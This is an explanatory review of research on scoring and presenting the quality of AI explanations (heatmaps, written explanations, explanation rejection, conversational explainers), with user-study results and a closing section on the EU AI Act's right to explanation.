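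Readers can properly use a faithfulness score only to judge how far to rely on the map. If the score is good, they can conclude from the relevance on the grass that the network uses the background, and be more careful with its decisions about other animals on lawns. If the score is poor, they should not conclude from map B that the grass is irrelevant. A concentration score would mislead them here, because it is higher for the false map.

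### A panel for skin lesions

In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tested how people judge a network when they see several numbers next to a relevance map. The network distinguishes melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from ordinary moles. The panel follows the design of SkinSplain, an earlier system by some of the same researchers, and had these parts beside the picture of the lesion:

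| Part of the panel | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Melanoma score (0 to 100) | How strongly the network's output favours melanoma |
| Reliability score (0 to 100) | How familiar the picture is to the network, judging by its most similar training pictures at each layer |
| Relevance map | Smoothed integrated gradients |
| Outline | The edge of the lesion as a human expert drew it |

Neither number measures the quality of the map. Replacing the map with random noise would not change the reliability score. Readers can use the expert outline to judge concentration by eye, but people who photograph their own moles would not have one.

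The 418 participants lived in the UK. The researchers balanced the sample by sex, age and region, but two thirds of the participants had a degree. Each participant judged one of five sets of 15 cases. Every set mixed right and wrong predictions and included some contradictory panels. For example, one panel had a melanoma score of 98 and a map that overlapped well with the outline, but a reliability score of 11. For each case, participants used sliders to rate their trust in the prediction, its trustworthiness and its accuracy. The 10% of participants who best estimated the system's accuracy could earn a bonus.

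Everyone saw the same kind of panel, but five groups received different introductions. The first group saw no examples, the second saw two confident predictions, the third saw two unconfident predictions, and the fourth saw one of each. The fifth group also saw one of each, and learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a picture could greatly change the prediction and the map even though the lesion was the same.

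People who knew about this limitation trusted the system's individual predictions slightly more than people who had seen no examples, averaging 0.73 compared with 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1. This may be because openness makes a system seem more trustworthy. On a general questionnaire about trust in the system, the groups did not differ after the researchers accounted for people's general tendency to trust AI. Whether the examples were confident or unconfident also made no difference.

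More trust is an improvement only if people trusted the network too little before. Ventura and colleagues measured calibration as the distance between people's ratings and each of six benchmarks, such as the network's accuracy on the cases they had seen. The same two groups differed significantly in calibration on three of the benchmarks when it was calculated from trust ratings and on four when it was calculated from accuracy estimates, so the effect depends on the benchmark.

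This kind of calibration is also a poor measure of how well participants judge single decisions. If the network was right in 11 of the 15 cases, a participant who rated every case at 73 would be almost perfectly calibrated without distinguishing any right predictions from wrong ones, which a reader needs to do when deciding whether to accept or reject one diagnosis.

Calibration did not improve with practice either, but participants never found out the correct diagnoses, so they had little to learn from. The researchers also could not fit a reliable model of calibration over time and could only track the level of trust, which fell very slightly over the 15 cases.

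The set of cases explained about 31% of the variation in the calibration of trust, and the introductions added about 3 percentage points. Ventura and colleagues conclude that people noticed how good the predictions were. But part of this effect comes from the calculation itself, because most of the benchmarks differ from set to set, so the distances from them would differ even if everyone gave the same ratings. The set explained only 6% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves.

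The ratings of trust, trustworthiness and accuracy were strongly correlated, at 0.87 to 0.93. If people don't distinguish these three when asked about each separately, they may well also confuse the network's confidence, the quality of a heatmap and the chance that a decision is right. The experiment can't show whether the reliability score helped, because no group saw the panel without it.

### Scores for written explanations

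The best evidence that a score can help comes from written explanations, not heatmaps. In *Believing without Seeing*, He, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025) studied models that answer questions about a picture and explain their answers in words. They were interested in users, such as blind people, who cannot see the picture and so cannot check the answer themselves. In one example, a model answers that a photograph was taken at noon, citing a clock and shadows that suggest a high sun. The correct answer is "afternoon", and the explanation never gives the time on the clock.

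Their first score, visual fidelity, is the share of the explanation's details that are true of the picture. A language model turns the explanation into yes-or-no questions such as "Is the street busy with traffic?", and a second model looks at the picture and answers them:

visual fidelity = questions answered "yes" / all questions

The second score, contrastiveness, measures whether the explanation rules out the other possible answers. The researchers hide every mention of an answer in the explanation and turn each possible answer into a statement, such as "The photo was taken at noon". Another model then estimates how probable it is that the explanation implies each statement:

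contrastiveness = probability for the chosen answer / sum of the probabilities for all answers

In the example, half the details were true of the picture, so visual fidelity was 0.50. The explanation implied "noon" with probability 0.98 but also "afternoon" with probability 0.72, so contrastiveness was 0.57. Multiplying the two scores gives about 0.29, which is low enough to be a clear warning to the reader.

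Visual fidelity measures how well an explanation matches the picture. It does not measure faithfulness, which is how well the explanation matches what the model used, so an explanation could describe a photograph perfectly and still give the wrong reason for the model's answer.

In the main experiment, participants saw a question, the model's answer and its explanation, but not the picture, and decided whether the answer was right. Half of the 100 answers were wrong. Each version of the screen had 30 participants, who gave 300 judgements in total:

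| Shown beside the explanation | Accuracy | Wrong answers believed | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 59.1% | 60.7% | 14.0% |
| A random number | 59.9% | 50.7% | 18.0% |
| Visual fidelity | 62.9% | 58.7% | 10.0% |
| Contrastiveness | 64.1% | 56.7% | 8.7% |
| Both scores | 66.4% | 48.7% | 11.3% |
| Product of the two | 70.2% | 45.3% | 8.7% |

With the product, accuracy rose by 11.1 percentage points and belief in wrong answers fell by 15.4 points. Showing a random number also reduced belief in wrong answers, by 10 points, apparently because it made people more hesitant. They also rejected more right answers and chose "unsure" more often, and their accuracy hardly changed. Much of the drop in over-reliance could therefore come from showing any number at all, while the gain in accuracy required an informative number.

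The accuracy figures leave out "unsure" responses. If these count as failures, participants judged 54% of the answers correctly without a score and 64% with the product, which is still a substantial gain.

Written summaries sometimes worked better than numeric scores. When He and colleagues replaced the visual fidelity score with a short list showing which details the checking model had confirmed and which it had not, accuracy rose from 62.9% to 68.6%. A similar list of answers that the explanation failed to rule out did slightly worse than the contrastiveness score. All participants were native English speakers in the United States with a degree, and the researchers note that the scores still need extensive testing with blind people.

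### Why these scores helped

The label on the score made little difference to accuracy, which stayed between 67.5% and 70.2% whether the researchers presented the product as visual fidelity, contrastiveness or a general "AI confidence". Participants seem to have used any percentage as an estimate of whether the answer was right. This worked because wrong answers tended to have explanations with low scores. A heatmap's faithfulness score may not be related to correctness in this way, as the wolf example shows, but readers may assume it is, even with a careful label.

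He and colleagues therefore examined how well each score works as a probability. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups answers with similar scores and compares each group's average score with its share of right answers. If answers with scores around 0.8 are right 60% of the time, that group has an error of 0.2. The result is the average over all groups, weighted by their size. The researchers showed participants four scores under the same label:

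| Score | Calibration error on the 100 questions | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.133 | 70.2% |
| Average of the two | 0.227 | 66.2% |
| Contrastiveness | 0.237 | 69.1% |
| Visual fidelity | 0.270 | 61.3% |

They report that calibration error explains about 60% of the variation in accuracy. The correlation is strong (about −0.77) and in the expected direction, but with only four scores it is not statistically significant. Contrastiveness was also nearly as helpful as the product, despite having a much larger calibration error.

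Calibration also depends on how often the model is right. On the full set of 500 questions, where the model answered 70% correctly, the average of the two scores had a lower calibration error than their product (0.109 against 0.164). On the 100 questions in the experiment, where 50% of the answers were correct, the product had the lower error. A score calibrated at one hospital could therefore mislead readers at another where the network makes more mistakes.

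The experiment had no group that saw the model's own confidence. For this model and type of question, confidence had a calibration error of only 0.046 on the full set, lower than that of any explanation score, although the product separated right from wrong answers somewhat better. On a harder set of university-level questions, the calibration error was 0.356 for confidence and 0.144 for the product. Explanation scores may be most useful where the model's confidence is unreliable. On easier questions, showing the confidence might have worked just as well.

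The method does not transfer directly to heatmaps because they contain no statements about the picture to check. In written explanations, false statements about the picture often accompany a wrong answer. Heatmap readers can also usually see the picture, so they have less need for a separate assessment of what it contains.

### Withholding poor explanations

A system can also use a quality score without showing it. In *Knowing What You Cannot Explain*, Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues (2025) propose that a system should give neither a prediction nor an explanation when the explanation is poor, and leave the decision to a person. A second model, the rejector, estimates the explanation's quality, and the system withholds both if the estimate falls below a threshold. A higher threshold lets fewer poor explanations through but leaves more decisions to people.

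The rejector, REX, takes as input each feature's relevance and the explanation's measured faithfulness and stability. It learns from explanations labeled as high or low quality, so its standard of quality depends on who or what assigned the labels. On five datasets of tables, such as medical records, the researchers simulated the labels. They labeled an explanation high quality if it was not among the 10% least faithful or the 10% least stable, and if its relevances mostly agreed with a list of features that should or should not matter.

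The results use AUROC, the probability that the rejector ranks a randomly chosen good explanation above a randomly chosen poor one, so guessing gives 0.5. REX scored between 0.67 and 0.99 on the five datasets and did better than the alternatives on each, partly because its inputs included the measured faithfulness and stability that were also used to make the labels.

Stradiotti and colleagues tested REX against human ratings, using a model that estimates the chance of scoring from a shot in football. Participants who knew the sport saw the players' positions, the model's estimate and arrows showing how much each feature raised or lowered it. Five people rated each of 1,050 explanations, and an average below 3 on a five-point scale counted as low quality. After the researchers removed explanations on which the raters disagreed strongly, REX had an AUROC of 0.64, compared with 0.53 for a version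 of the PASTA-score and 0.46 for the model's confidence. REX was therefore only modestly good at identifying explanations that people disliked, and the model's confidence was no help.

In the football test, quality means that people agreed with the explanation. A rejector trained only on such labels would probably withhold map A, because it marks the grass, and show map B. With the combined rule from the simulated datasets, the system might withhold both, A for being implausible and B for being unfaithful. Withholding both would protect someone who only needs a decision about one photograph, because a person would then make that decision. But it would also hide from readers the map that reveals the network's reliance on grass, so developers would need to examine the withheld maps. Stradiotti and colleagues did not test whether people make better decisions when a system withholds explanations.

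### Relevance for each part of the object

Another approach replaces the picture with a list of parts. Tursun, Kalkan and colleagues (2024), in *Part-based Quantitative Analysis for Heatmaps*, start from images in which people have outlined parts such as a head or a wheel. They mark every pixel with at least half of the maximum relevance and compute for each part:

recall = marked pixels in the part / all pixels in the part

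precision = marked pixels on the whole object / all marked pixels

part score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The background has its own score, which is high when the heatmap leaves the background unmarked. The researchers then summarise the scores over many images, so the result describes the network's general behaviour rather than a single decision.

The threshold can remove the most important information. Suppose again that each patch's relevance is spread evenly over its area, so that the large lawn is faint. Then only the head is bright enough to count as marked in both map A and map B. Both get a part score of 1 for the head, 0 for the body and 0.94 for the background. A reader would conclude that the network ignores the grass, even from the true map.

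Adding up the relevance in each region avoids this problem, because readers don't have to multiply brightness by area in their heads. Map A would become "head 44%, grass 33%, body 22%, sky 0%", and map B "head 56%, body 33%, sky 11%, grass 0%". Such a list can still be false, as map B's is, and someone has to decide which regions to include.

Tursun and colleagues give some evidence that part scores are useful to developers. Among four networks, those with fewer errors had higher part scores. In another test, they divided chest X-rays into six lung regions and found that a network concentrated on the left lung for Covid-19 and more often on the right lung for viral pneumonia. They retrained it with random patches of the images erased, after which it used both lungs more evenly and its accuracy rose from 94.97% to 96.03%. Erasing random patches is a common way to improve networks, so the gain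 may have little to do with the bias they found.

They also asked GPT-4 to turn the part scores into reports for people without technical training. They found the reports easy to read but shallow, and their suggestions too general. In one report, GPT-4 praised a network for the reliable "detection and segmentation" of car bodies and reptile heads, although the network only classifies whole images. GPT-4 had mistaken a property of the heatmaps for a skill of the network, and a lay reader would be unlikely to notice. The researchers did not test the reports or the part scores with lay readers, and they warn that a high part score does not mean the network is good at its task.

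### Asking questions about the map

A fixed summary can't address a particular reader's misunderstanding. In *Conversational Explanations*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built EMCEE, a chat system that answers free-form questions about a relevance map. They used LLaVA-1.5, an open model that handles text and images, to generate conversations about four attribution methods. A second model removed answers it classified as false, and the researchers trained LLaVA-1.5 on the rest. They repeated this for five rounds.

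Sixty people who had never been involved in research on explaining AI tried to choose the most accurate of three image classifiers by comparing the classifiers' heatmaps for pictures on which all three gave the same answer. They did this before and after talking to EMCEE, talking to the untrained LLaVA-1.5, or studying the explanations alone for 15 minutes. Random guessing would be correct 33% of the time.

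| Maps | EMCEE, before → after | LLaVA-1.5, before → after | Studying alone, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 80% → 92% | 76% → 84% | 80% → 84% |
| SHAP | 48% → 80% | 48% → 60% | 44% → 48% |
| LIME | 36% → 52% | 36% → 44% | 36% → 32% |
| Integrated gradients | 20% → 44% | 24% → 28% | 20% → 24% |

For every method, accuracy rose most after conversations with EMCEE. Each figure comes from only five people, so the individual rows are uncertain, but the difference between the groups over time was statistically significant overall.

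Zhang and colleagues chose pictures for which the more accurate classifiers had more reasonable heatmaps, so that anyone who understood the maps could find the best classifier. Participants may have learned to read the maps, or only to choose the classifier whose map looked most sensible. Choosing the most sensible-looking map can fail with real networks, because it would lead people to prefer map B to map A. The experiment also didn't test whether people can recognise a wrong decision.

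Participants' trust in the explanations also rose by 0.65 to 1.10 points on a seven-point scale after they talked to EMCEE. Trust in integrated gradients rose even though people still chose the wrong classifier more than half the time when using its maps. In a sample of EMCEE's answers, 80% to 87% were factually correct, depending on the type of question. Newer models would probably make fewer mistakes, but a reader who needs to ask what a heatmap means can't easily tell which answers are false.

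The questions show what static heatmaps leave out. Of 358 questions, 168 concerned the explanation on the screen, such as what the colours in a SHAP map represent. Another 103 went beyond that explanation, for example by asking how the network would classify an animal with an important part of its body hidden. EMCEE could answer such questions only in words, whereas a system that also ran the network on an altered picture could give the actual result.

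### What a score must satisfy

The most useful number for a reader who only has to accept or reject an answer is the chance that the answer is right. A designer should therefore first check whether a calibrated confidence score is enough. In the experiment by Labarta and colleagues, people judged answers better with confidence scores than with any of the heatmaps.

A score for the heatmap is useful when the reader wants to know what the network relies on. To serve that purpose, it must get worse when a false map replaces a true one. The reliability score in the skin-lesion panel doesn't change after such a swap, and a concentration score can improve.

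The score must also be reliable for a single image, because that is all the reader sees. Tomsett and colleagues found that AOPC was not consistent enough from image to image, so showing "faithfulness: 83%" would suggest more precision than the measure has. A warning that appears only when the map fails several tests would be less misleading, and readers would be less likely to mistake it for the probability that the network's answer is right.

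If readers will treat the quality score as a probability, developers need to calibrate it on cases like those the readers will meet, with a similar share of wrong answers, and check it again when the network or its users change. They also shouldn't optimise the heatmaps for the displayed score.

Finally, developers should test the score with people doing the actual task and compare their results with those of groups shown no score, a random score or the network's own confidence.

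### The right to an explanation in the EU

European law gives some people a right to an explanation, but not specifically to a heatmap or a quality score. Article 86 of the EU AI Act, as reproduced in RGPD's *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, covers decisions that an organisation makes using the output of certain high-risk AI systems. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and they consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The organisation that used the system must provide these explanations, not the company that built it.

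The right covers the systems listed in Annex III of the Act, except those for critical infrastructure. The list includes systems for employment, education and access to essential services. AI that is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, falls under a different annex, so Article 86 would not normally cover a network for diagnosing skin lesions.

Austria's social ministry, the Sozialministerium (2025), gave 2 August 2026 as the date from which the article would apply. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), an amending law published on 24 July 2026 postponed the rules on classifying Annex III systems as high-risk, and the duties that follow from this, to 2 December 2027. These rules are in Chapter III. The European Commission's *Article 86* page, which uses the amended text, lists the right to an explanation under Chapter IX.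 The right therefore appears to have applied since 2 August 2026, as planned. It is less clear whether anyone can use it before December 2027, because it depends on a system being high-risk and the classification rules do not apply yet.

According to an essay published by AlgoSoc, the article will probably have limited practical effect, partly because the EU's data protection law already contains an equivalent right. The article also contains no test for whether an explanation is accurate. If a lender's network based a third of its score on an applicant's postcode, a summary like map B that left out the postcode could seem clear to the applicant but omit a main element of the decision.
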